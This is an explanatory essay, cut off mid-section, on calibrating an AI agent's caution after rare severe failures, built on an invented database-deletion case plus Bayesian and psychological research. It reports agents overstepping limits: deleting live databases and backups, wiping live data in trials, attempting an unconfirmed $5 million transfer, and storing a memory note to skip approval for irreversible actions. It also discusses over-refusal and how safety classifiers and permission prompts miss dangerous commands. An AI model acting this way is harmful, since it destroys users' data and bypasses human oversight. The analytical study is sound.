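# Learning from rare, severe mistakes without becoming excessively cautious

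## Reacting too little or too much to one severe failure

A severe failure is a rare event that does far more harm than an ordinary error, such as a plane crash or the loss of a company's records. Anyone who causes one and keeps working has to change something, but it is seldom obvious how much. Psychologists study this question in people and animals, and decision theorists study it in the abstract. It has recently become a practical problem for companies that let AI systems act on their own in live computer systems.

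The running example is an invented case. A company uses a maintenance agent to clean up old databases. The agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that can issue commands through tools. It has run 2,000 jobs, 20 of which involved ambiguous database names. In one of those 20, the agent mistook a customer's live database for a test copy and deleted the data.

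Suppose the agent now avoids that one database and otherwise works as before. The rule is sound but nearly useless, because the next ambiguous name will probably belong to another customer. This is under-reaction, which means changing so little after a failure that the same kind of failure stays too likely. Now suppose the agent refuses all deletions instead. No customer will lose data that way, but the agent's job was to delete things, and the accident gave no reason to distrust the 1,980 jobs in which the name was clear. This is over-reaction, which means becoming cautious where the failure gave no good reason for it.

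A plausible middle course is to proceed when the name is clear and ask a person when it is ambiguous, which on past experience means 20 questions in 2,000 jobs. This is a proportionate update if it matches what the accident showed about risk and harm. Checking this takes a calculation, which is in the next section. The three responses differ mostly in the scope of the lesson, meaning the situations in which the agent behaves differently because of the failure: one database, every database, or those with ambiguous names.

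Real agents have made similar mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes. In April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent in the invented case mistook something live for something disposable, which is common enough that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a category for it. Its post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes", in which an agent believes that a resource is only for testing when other people share it. The same post describes an agent that, when a user said "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar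 name and tried to delete it.

### Some terms from machine learning

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as asking when a name is ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Finishing a clean-up might score +1 and losing a customer database −10,000. The system has to try actions to learn from them, but some are too harmful to try. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which may experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

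Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here perhaps a few hundred clean-up requests with the right response to each. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories such as "dangerous" and "harmless". A refusal occurs when a model, or a classifier placed around it, declines a request.

A false positive is a harmless case treated as dangerous, as when the agent stops before deleting what really is a test copy. A false negative is a dangerous case treated as harmless, which is how the customer lost the database. Reacting too little to a failure leaves too many false negatives, and reacting too much adds false positives.

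### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

The maintenance agent's developers have one example, and even a large company has few. Anthropic's post describes a classifier that checks the riskier commands of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. To test it, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions but only 52 real dangerous ones, because an agent had to attempt each one in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. With 52 cases, one more miss raises the measured miss rate by about two percentage points.

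Collecting more ordinary data helps less than one might hope. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved that no method can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet in the sample to within a given percentage for every possible distribution of events. Some assumption about the structure of the events is necessary. So 2,000 job records do not settle how likely another, still unseen disaster is. Someone has to assume which jobs resemble which, and the records alone cannot justify that assumption.

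One accident can also have many causes. The PocketOS deletion is a good example because the hosting company, Railway, published its own account. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token stored on the user's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, the interface carried out deletions immediately with no undo, and the agent had decided by itself that deleting was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. If any one of these had been different, the outage might not have happened. Each suggests a different lesson, and we cannot tell from a single accident which lesson matters most for the next.

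People also have trouble with this. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, an essay about individuals and organisations, describes how some learners see a rare event as so peculiar, and so affected by outside interference, that they learn little from it. Others respond to the uncertainty by acting cautiously or relying on what they already believed. These responses could lead to both errors, though applying the essay to machines is an analogy.

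An agent may also repeat a severe mistake. Unlike a person who remembers wiping a customer's data, a language-model agent starts each job from the same state unless someone stores the lesson, so job 2,001 begins just as job 1 did. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, came close to testing the invented example. They gave small downloadable models database tasks with hazards that the prompts did not warn about. Two of the tasks asked the agent only to clean up or reset "staging", the usual name for a test area. On one database system, Valkey, the researchers had put the live data in the slot that every connection opens first. Although the instructions said which slot was which, the agents wiped live data in 42 of 72 trials of those two tasks. The researchers chose the layout and the models were small, so the rate is not an estimate for commercial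 agents, but it fairly illustrates what happens when a hazard stays in place and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

The cost of caution, finally, is spread thin. If the agent refuses 2,000 clean-ups and each refusal costs somebody five minutes, the company loses about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Nobody files an incident report about five minutes. (Language models' refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal, have at least been measured, and have a section of their own below.)

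Asking for permission is less disruptive than refusing, but people stop reading the questions when an agent asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one ordinary prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was making the case for its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so careful engineers may well do better than 13.6%. Those limitations are less likely to explain the decline within a session. The decline suggests that an agent that asks 20 times in 2,000 jobs will get more thoughtful answers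 than one that asks 2,000 times, and may therefore be safer as well as less annoying.

### Moving a threshold and improving discrimination

"Be more careful" can mean two quite different changes, and much of the later material depends on telling them apart.

Suppose a classifier gives each proposed deletion a danger score, and the agent stops to ask whenever the score passes a threshold. The developers test this on 100 deletions that would hit live data and 1,000 that would not. The agent stops to ask about 84 of the dangerous deletions and 159 of the harmless ones. After the accident, the developers lower the threshold but leave the scores unchanged. The agent now asks about 98 of the dangerous deletions and 500 of the harmless ones.

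Alternatively, they give the classifier one more fact, such as whether any customer has used the database in the past day. Live databases now score further above test copies, and with a suitable threshold the agent stops 93 of the dangerous deletions and only 67 of the harmless ones. Both kinds of error have fallen, whereas moving the threshold alone can only reduce one kind by increasing the other. The extra fact has improved the system's discrimination, which is how well it tells dangerous cases from harmless ones regardless of where the threshold is set.

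Signal detection theory puts a number on each. Let H be the share of dangerous cases that the system stops and FA the share of harmless cases that it stops (the "false alarms"). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination. The second, c, measures where the threshold sits, and it falls as the system becomes readier to stop. The invented figures assume that the scores of the dangerous and the harmless deletions follow bell curves of equal width.

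| Version of the classifier | Dangerous deletions stopped, of 100 | Harmless deletions stopped, of 1,000 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 159 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 98 | 500 | 2 | −1 |
| Better discrimination | 93 | 67 | 3 | 0 |

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model acts too rarely or too often. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on a test of when to call a tool. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, with equal weight given to cases where the model should call the tool and cases where it should not. But one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. A developer who looked only at accuracy would treat the two models alike, although the first needs to call the tool more often and the second less often.

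Present evidence suggests that instructions mostly change the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation). Prompts that stressed refusing lowered c to 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and c shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. More explicit wording made the models more likely to refuse but didn't reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The three most advanced models were given only about 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open models. If this result carries over to agents, telling the maintenance agent to "take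 great care with deletions" will reduce disasters mainly by making it stop more often, including when it doesn't need to.

Training can shift a model's threshold for acting with or without improving its discrimination. When Dong and colleagues trained models to imitate copies of themselves that had been artificially pushed towards acting, the threshold moved but discrimination did not change significantly. Training on correct answers instead raised discrimination and also moved the threshold. Successive releases of commercial models show both patterns. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found that a newer DeepSeek model was readier to act than its predecessor but had almost the same discrimination (a d′ of 1.32 against 1.27). GPT-5.5 was readier to act than GPT-5.4 and also discriminated better (1.78 against 1.37).

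Anthropic's filter also combines the two changes. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision under an instruction to err towards blocking. It stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reasons at length about the actions the first has flagged, and the two together stop only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. By the formulas above, adding the second stage raises d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.8. These values are rough because there were only 52 dangerous cases, but they suggest that the extra reasoning improved discrimination, and that Anthropic used this gain, and gave up some safety, to reduce interruptions.

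### Where a lesson can be stored

A lesson such as "ask when the name is ambiguous" can be stored in the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change these weights. The lesson is then present wherever the model is used, but nobody can open the weights and read it, and training on a few deletions may also change how the model handles requests unrelated to databases.

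The second place is a filter around the model, which checks inputs or outputs and can block them regardless of what the model would have done. An outside observer can easily mistake a filter's decision for the model's. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the two separately for Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts. An input classifier stopped 794 and the model itself refused 790, so retraining the model would not have changed about half of those refusals.

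The third is written memory, text that the agent saves and reads again on later jobs. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes how a system can accumulate experience this way without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning as a change to an agent's weights, to the material stored outside them, or to both. A note is quick to write and anyone can read it, but it is easy to word too broadly. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete one file without checking first, and the agent saved a note that this user never wants to be asked for approval, "even for irreversible actions".

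The choice of where to apply a lesson limits which lessons are possible. Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes against several database systems. One mistake was a clean-up meant for staging data but aimed at live data. Neither restricted permissions nor a list of forbidden command patterns stopped it on any of the three systems where they tested both, because the command was an ordinary deletion of a kind the agent was allowed to make. The error was a mismatch between the command and the request, which a filter that checks only commands cannot detect. Anthropic's classifier also reads the user's messages, so it at least has the necessary information, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger and then wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

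Developers can also reduce the damage an agent's mistakes cause without changing the agent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard. In scripted tests, Kaya and colleagues recovered every protected record on all four systems where they tried the vendor's minimum recommended backup setup. An agent needs to ask fewer questions when its deletions can be undone.

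## How much one failure should change an agent's behaviour

How strongly an agent should react to an accident depends on how likely a repeat is, how much harm a repeat would do and how much the extra caution would limit the agent's work. It helps to estimate these separately, because an accident can change one without changing the others. The deletion in the running example might show that losing a customer's database does ten times as much harm as the developers had assumed, without making another loss more likely.

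### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the chance that a deletion destroys live data, L the cost of that loss and c the cost of asking a person first. Going ahead costs pL on average. Asking costs c, provided the person always gives the right answer. The agent should therefore ask when pL is larger than c, which is to say when

p > c / L

Suppose a question takes five minutes of somebody's time, and recovering a lost database takes 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks. The agent should then ask about any deletion with more than a 0.1% chance of going wrong. If recovery takes 50,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

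*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) derives a version of this rule for voice assistants. It counts the loss from a wrong action as the harm done plus the benefit the right action would have brought, so the threshold is c divided by that sum. The benefit of a routine clean-up is tiny compared with the loss of a database, so including it hardly changes the threshold, and estimating L accurately matters more. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an irreversible mistake early in a task does harm beyond the action itself, because it limits which corrections are possible later. For the maintenance agent, L should include the later work that needed the lost data and perhaps the loss of the customer.

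### Estimating the chance of a repeat

One failure in 2,000 jobs suggests a rate of 1 in 2,000, but a true rate of 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000 could also have produced that record. Bayesian statistics handles this by starting from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate seemed before the jobs began, and then updating it with the outcomes. A convenient prior for a rate is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It gives each possible rate θ a weight proportional to

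θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

If every job carries the same risk and the jobs do not affect one another, the probability of f failures and s successes is proportional to θ^f × (1 − θ)^s. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + f, b + s). Its average is the estimate of p for the next job:

(a + f) / (a + b + f + s)

Statisticians call this beta-binomial updating. In effect, a and b count the failures and successes that the agent starts with. Beta(1, 999) amounts to one failure in 1,000 earlier jobs and might come from a vendor's records of similar agents. Under Beta(1, 1), the flat prior, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible.

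Suppose the accident came last. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, 1,999 successes bring the estimate for all jobs down to 1/2,999, or 0.033%, and the failure raises it to 2/3,000, or 0.067%. That is still below the 0.1% threshold, so by this calculation the agent should carry on without asking about any job. It would under-react because the calculation averages 20 risky jobs with 1,980 safe ones.

| Jobs counted | Prior | Estimate before the failure | Estimate after it |
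|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | Beta(1, 999) | 0.033% | 0.067% |
| 20 with ambiguous names | Beta(1, 999) | 0.098% | 0.196% |
| 20 with ambiguous names | Flat | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,980 with clear names | Beta(1, 999) | 0.034% | 0.034% |

For the ambiguous names alone, the two priors give estimates that differ by a factor of 46, but both are above 0.1%. The clear names stay below it. So the agent should ask about ambiguous names and proceed with the rest, which was the middle course suggested earlier. In another 2,000 jobs like these, asking about the 20 ambiguous names would take 100 minutes and prevent an expected loss of 196 minutes under the first prior, or about 9,100 under the flat one. Asking about the 1,980 clear names would take 9,900 minutes to prevent an expected loss of about 3,300. (Everything here depends on which jobs the developers count together, a choice that the next section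 takes up.)

Now suppose a lost database wastes 50,000 minutes. The threshold is then 0.01%, and even the pre-accident estimate for all jobs, 0.033%, is above it, so the agent should have been asking about every deletion before anything went wrong. Asking every time is the right policy, though it would look like an over-reaction to a colleague who still assumed the smaller loss.

A proportionate update can therefore be large. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the accident only doubles the estimate for ambiguous names, but this moves it across the threshold, so the agent goes from never asking about them to always asking. If the developers had put the loss from an accident at 5,000 minutes and learned from this one that it was 50,000, that single event would justify asking about all 2,000 jobs.

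### When the person's answer may be wrong

If an answer prevents the harm in only a share h of the dangerous cases, asking saves hpL and the threshold becomes c / (hL). The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users are that inattentive, a threshold of 0.01% rises to about 0.074%. That is above the 0.034% risk for a clear name, so asking about clear names would no longer be worthwhile, even with the larger loss from a failure.

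*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out the same trade-off for a simulated robot arm. After a failed attempt, the robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair carries ten times the penalty of a retry, and a question carries three times the penalty. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause the remaining 5%. If the person always named the true cause, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. With the simulated person, that threshold rises to 41%. If a question carries the same penalty as ten retries, the robot should never ask.

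The models Pathak and Krishna tested did not behave this way. A fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often the six fairly small open models, which take both images and text, asked one. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers retested, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. Larger models may do better. Still, Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs, and not on the model's own confidence, which seems sound advice for an agent that deletes databases.

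An agent can also refuse the job, which can make checking first pointless when the stakes are very high. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that an imperfect check is worthwhile only in a middle range of possible losses. Suppose a deletion has a one-in-eleven risk, a check takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, and refusing loses an hour. If the possible loss is under about 190 minutes, the agent should delete without checking. If it is over about 4,900 minutes, the agent should refuse without checking, because a reassuring result would still leave a 1.1% risk, and the expected loss from that risk is nearly as large as the loss from refusing. With a check that is right 99% of the time, the upper limit rises to about 54,000 minutes, so the agent can do useful work that it would otherwise have to refuse.

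### How far one event should move an estimate

The beta-binomial formula has another form that shows when one failure matters. Let n be the number of observations behind the current estimate, counting those in the prior. Then

new estimate = old estimate + [1 / (n + 1)] × (outcome − old estimate)

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The fraction 1 / (n + 1) is the learning rate, the share of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. When n is 21, as it is for the ambiguous names under the flat prior before the accident, the learning rate is about 4.5%. If the developers had instead seen 1,000 failures in a million comparable jobs, one more would move the estimate from 0.1% to 0.1001%. They already knew that such accidents happen at that rate, and the latest one gives them almost no reason to change anything, however painful it was. People seem to follow this logic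 at least roughly. In a review of the experimental work, Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, report that participants tend to use higher learning rates when their estimates are still uncertain.

An accident can also reveal a cause that the developers had thought unlikely, which counting outcomes misses. Suppose they were 99% sure that the agent misreads only one ambiguous name in 10,000, and gave a 1% chance to a fault that makes it misread one in ten. After nineteen successes, the probability of the fault falls to 0.14%. The failure then raises it to 58%, because a failure is a thousand times more likely with the fault than without it. The estimated risk of failure on the next job with an ambiguous name rises from 0.024% to 5.8%.

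If the developers had not thought of the fault at all, Bayesian updating could not have revealed it, because it never raises a probability from zero. They would have to notice that the accident fits none of their explanations and add a new one. The log of how the agent confused two names may help them do this more than any number of further outcomes would.

### Noise or a changed world

All these estimates assume that the true rate stays the same. If it may have changed, old records should count for less and the latest outcome for more. Suppose that a month ago the customer began giving live databases names like those of test copies, and that the agent has had four ambiguous jobs since then, the last of which was the deletion. The flat prior gives a risk of 33% for the next ambiguous job if only those four are counted, compared with 9.1% if all 20 are.

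Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people learn faster when the odds keep changing. Eighteen participants repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which paid out on each trial. For 120 trials, blue paid out 75% of the time. For another 170, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants had the changeable phase first. Participants did learn faster in the changeable phase, and in both phases their learning rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner, a program that calculated the best estimate from the same outcomes. People can also adjust separately for good and bad outcomes. The participants in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* learned faster from losses when losses helped predict what would come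 next than when they did not.

Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, repeated the task with moderately painful electric shocks in place of money and analysed 30 people. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about how anxious they usually feel adjusted their learning rate less between the stable and changeable phases (a correlation of −0.42). They did not learn faster overall, so this fault differs from reacting too strongly to everything bad. Someone who uses one learning rate everywhere will tend to overreact to chance events while the world is stable and adapt too slowly when it changes.

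Later studies complicate the link with anxiety. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* links the weaker adjustment to features shared by anxiety and depression, and finds it for shocks, gains and losses. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, with 427 participants, links the expectation of change to how anxious people felt at the time, not how anxious they usually were. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* preregistered the prediction that anxious people would learn especially fast from punishment when outcomes were uncertain. Instead, they learned faster from rewards when outcomes were noisy and the odds changed slowly.

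McCoy and Lawson (2025) tested Browning's pattern most directly in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, by varying noise and change independently. The pattern did not appear among their first 80 participants. Among the next 160, it appeared only for learning from losses, and only when noise was low. It is safer to conclude that some people have trouble telling noise from change than that anxious people over-react to failure. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* shows how such trouble could arise. A simulated learner that cannot estimate noise treats any loss as evidence that the world has changed, and so learns too fast.

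The arithmetic holds for any learner, but the findings about anxious people apply to AI systems only by analogy. These tasks also run for hundreds of trials, so a learner can detect change from repeated surprises, as the Bayesian learner does. The maintenance agent's developers have only one deletion, so they will have to look for other signs of change, such as a new naming scheme or a recent update to the model.

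### Judging a decision by its outcome

People also judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions that stated the odds. In one, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The gap averaged 0.70 across all the matched cases, although the physician or patient had the same information in both versions.

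Baron and Hershey ran four more experiments to rule out other explanations. One was that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. When 41 people also rated the arguments, their ratings fitted this idea for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests, so it can only be part of the explanation. The bias also persisted with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler could have no extra information, so a suspicion that the physician knew something more cannot fully explain it. In a further experiment, even people who said that outcomes should not matter predicted that physicians whose patients had done badly would be less competent in future.

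The last experiment is the most relevant to learning from failure. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks on behalf of both of them, with red cards winning money. An ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and a second deck had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck, lost, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. Switching was sensible, because drawing a black card was evidence that the unknown deck held many of them, whereas the ordinary deck's mix was already known. Yet 12 participants became less willing to let this classmate choose for them, and only 3 became more willing. In another version, the classmate won with the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. This was less sensible, because the win was evidence that the unknown deck was a good one, but 13 participants became more willing and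 only 1 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The 44 participants who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked in their first experiment thought they should not. For many people, then, judging a decision by its outcome may be more a sincere view than a slip, but it is still a poor basis for changing an agent.

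Outcome bias can push developers towards either error. With a loss of 5,000 minutes and the Beta(1, 999) prior, the agent was narrowly right to go ahead with the ambiguous name, since the estimated risk was 0.098%. The accident is a reason to ask next time but does not show that the earlier policy was reckless. Good luck can also hide a bad decision. In one *AgentAbstain* test, an agent attempted an implausible $5 million transfer without seeking confirmation, and the transfer failed only because the account did not hold enough money. A company that reviews only cases that caused a loss would learn nothing from this near miss.

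Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. Developers who have the agent's full log can instead check how risky the deletion looked beforehand.

### When the loss would be ruinous

The cost-ratio rule treats a 0.01% chance of losing 50,000 minutes as no worse than a certain loss of five. A company that would go bankrupt over one lost database can fairly object that it would not survive to benefit from a rule that works well on average. Small risks also add up over many jobs. With the Beta(1, 999) prior and 1,980 jobs without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 2,000 jobs with clear names is 2,000/4,979, or 40%.

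Heavy-tailed losses, where a few enormous cases dominate the average, cause a further difficulty. Suppose the chance that an accident loses more than x minutes is proportional to 1/x. Then accidents losing between 1,000 and 10,000 minutes add as much to the average as those losing between 100 and 1,000, as does each further tenfold range. The average is therefore infinite, so any L calculated from past accidents is too low, and the correct threshold for asking is zero.

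One response is to use the maximin rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible result is the least bad, regardless of probability. This rule does not necessarily require the maintenance agent to refuse every deletion, as it may seem to, because a disk that nobody cleans can fill up and bring down the customer's live service. Since a one-in-a-billion disaster counts as much as a likely one under maximin, the choice depends on which disasters somebody happened to imagine.

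A more sensible approach is to keep the rule but change how it weighs losses. Suppose the company has reserves worth 60,000 minutes of work and treats each halving of them as equally bad (its utility is logarithmic). Losing 50,000 minutes is then about 20 times as bad as losing 5,000, and the threshold drops from 0.01% to about 0.005%. As the possible loss approaches the whole reserve, the threshold approaches zero. This answers much of the objection from ruin, though it still requires a believable upper limit on the loss.

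The objection succeeds when nobody will put a price on the loss, as with deaths. Developers then need a separate limit on the chance that such a loss ever happens. Under the beta-binomial calculation, an agent must complete nearly 200,000 jobs without a failure before the estimated chance of one in the next 2,000 falls to 1%. By then the agent and the databases would probably have changed. For losses that do have a price, developers can instead limit the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk.

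For the database, a tested backup is a much quicker solution because it caps L. If restoring the data takes at most two working weeks, the company can go back to comparing expected costs, and the agent needs to ask only about the ambiguous names.

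## How widely the lesson should apply

The calculation led to the middle course, asking only about ambiguous names, because the developers had already sorted the jobs by name. They could have sorted them by other features of the accident. The lost database had an ambiguous name, but it also belonged to a particular customer, and the agent was deleting something at the time. Another job may share one of these features but not the others. To decide how widely to apply the lesson, the developers have to infer which features caused the accident.

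### Shepard's law

Animals face the same problem. A bird that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar berry should avoid others of that kind, but it can't tell from one berry how much the kind varies. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard worked out what such a learner should expect. He represented objects as points in a "psychological space", where distance measures how different two objects seem to the learner. The poisonous berries fill some region of this space. The bird knows that the region includes the berry it ate, but not how large the region is or where its edges are.

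Suppose the berries differ only in colour and the region has width m. If every position of the region around the first berry is equally likely, a berry at distance d lies inside it with probability 1 − d/m, or zero if d is greater than m. The bird then averages over all the widths that the region might have. If it knows nothing about such widths except their average, s, the chance that the new berry is also poisonous is exactly

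g(d) = e^(−d/s)

which gives 37% at a distance of s, 14% at 2s and 5% at 3s. Other reasonable assumptions about the widths lead to nearly the same curve, according to Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Psychologists call a curve like this a generalization gradient, because it shows how quickly a learned reaction weakens as situations grow less like the original one.

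Measured gradients come close to this shape once researchers map the objects so that those the learner finds similar lie close together. The law appears to hold beyond humans. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that it fits how bees generalize between places at different distances and directions from a landmark.

### Choosing between categories

Databases do not vary along one scale as colours do. A later, Bayesian version of the theory allows for this by letting the learner consider any categories at all. Each category h gets a prior probability, which the learner updates after the accident. Then

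P(new job shares the danger) = the sum of P(h | accident) over every h that contains the new job

Suppose the developers consider four explanations. In each, every job in one category carries a 5% risk of disaster and all other jobs carry none.

| Jobs that carry the danger | Number, of 2,000 | Probability before the accident | After it, by the size principle | After it, from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
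| This one database | 2 | 5% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Ambiguous names | 20 | 50% | 47.5% | 79% |
| This customer's databases | 100 | 25% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| All deletions | 2,000 | 20% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

The accident fits all four, so a learner that uses nothing else has no reason to change their probabilities. A job with a clear name for a different customer would still have a 20% chance of sharing the danger, which makes the risk of disaster 1%. That is ten times the 0.1% threshold that applied when a lost database wasted 5,000 minutes, so the agent would have to ask about every deletion.

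The accident is more informative if it was a random draw from the dangerous jobs. In that case, a category of 2,000 jobs had only one chance in 2,000 of producing this particular accident, while a category of 20 had one chance in 20. Dividing each prior by the size of the category therefore favours narrow explanations, which is the size principle. It cuts the risk for the other customer's clear name to about 0.01%, and the agent can go ahead. The effect grows with each accident. If another customer's ambiguously named database is the next to go, only two explanations survive, and ambiguous names are 25,000 times as probable as all deletions. (If a tester had picked the jobs on purpose, the principle would not apply, because the choice would reflect the tester's interests.)

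The last column also uses the 1,999 jobs that did no harm. If every deletion carried a 5% risk, the agent would have destroyed about 100 databases. An ambiguous name from another customer has a 79% chance of carrying that same 5% risk, so its overall risk is about 4%. For a clear name from the same customer, the risk is about 0.03%. The agent should ask about the ambiguous name and go ahead with the clear one.

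The priors matter a great deal. If the developers had given each explanation 25%, the size principle would have led them to put 89% on the fault being peculiar to this one database, which anyone who works with such systems knows is unlikely.

### What rats learn from one illness

Rats seem to be born with some knowledge of which cues go with which harms. A rat that falls ill after tasting something new avoids that taste afterwards, often after a single illness, even if the illness came hours later. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes a 1966 experiment in which the psychologists Garcia and Koelling tested what rats take the cause to be. Rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks to the feet. When they later tested the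 taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. All the rats had met the same cues, so this difference cannot be because one cue was easier to notice.

Garcia and Koelling had no control groups, however, and they paired the cues with illness or shock several times. Illness might make a rat wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of sights and sounds. Miller and Domjan found that both effects exist but fade within hours. In 1981 they ruled out these effects as the explanation by giving each rat both an illness and a shock, a day apart, with the cue coming before only one of them. After a single pairing, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness and a light that had come before shock, but showed no sign of having learned from a taste before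 shock or a light before illness.

Adult rats might still have learned from experience that food causes illness, so Gemberling and Domjan tested one-day-old pups, using a cardboard surface instead of the light. The pups avoided the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies that make the full comparison, five of them from the same laboratory, so there is less evidence than the effect's place in textbooks suggests. But the result in newborns is hard to explain without some inborn expectation about what causes what.

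In Bayesian terms, the rat starts with a high prior that the taste caused its illness and a very low prior that the light did, so one illness is enough to make it avoid the taste. Such a prior can also mislead. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who became ill after a dinner of filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. The cause was probably flu, but Seligman could not stand the sauce from then on, even after learning about the flu.

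### Measuring how far fear spreads

*Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* (Kaczkurkin and Lissek, 2013) describes how Lissek and colleagues used ten rings of graded size to measure gradients in people. For half of the participants, a mild shock to the wrist often follows the largest ring and never follows the smallest. For the other half, the sizes are reversed. The experimenters then add the eight rings in between, which are never followed by a shock. On some trials, participants rate the risk of a shock. On others, a sudden burst of noise makes them blink, and electrodes under the eye record how strong the blink is, because people startle more when they are frightened.

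If fear falls by equal steps from the dangerous ring to the safe one, the gradient is a straight line. If it drops steeply and then levels off, fear has spread less. One common measure is the average response to the dangerous and safe rings minus the average response to the rings in between. If the dangerous ring scores 80 and the safe one 20, scores of 68, 56, 44 and 32 for four rings in between form a straight line and give a difference of 0. Scores of 44, 28, 20 and 20 give a difference of 22.

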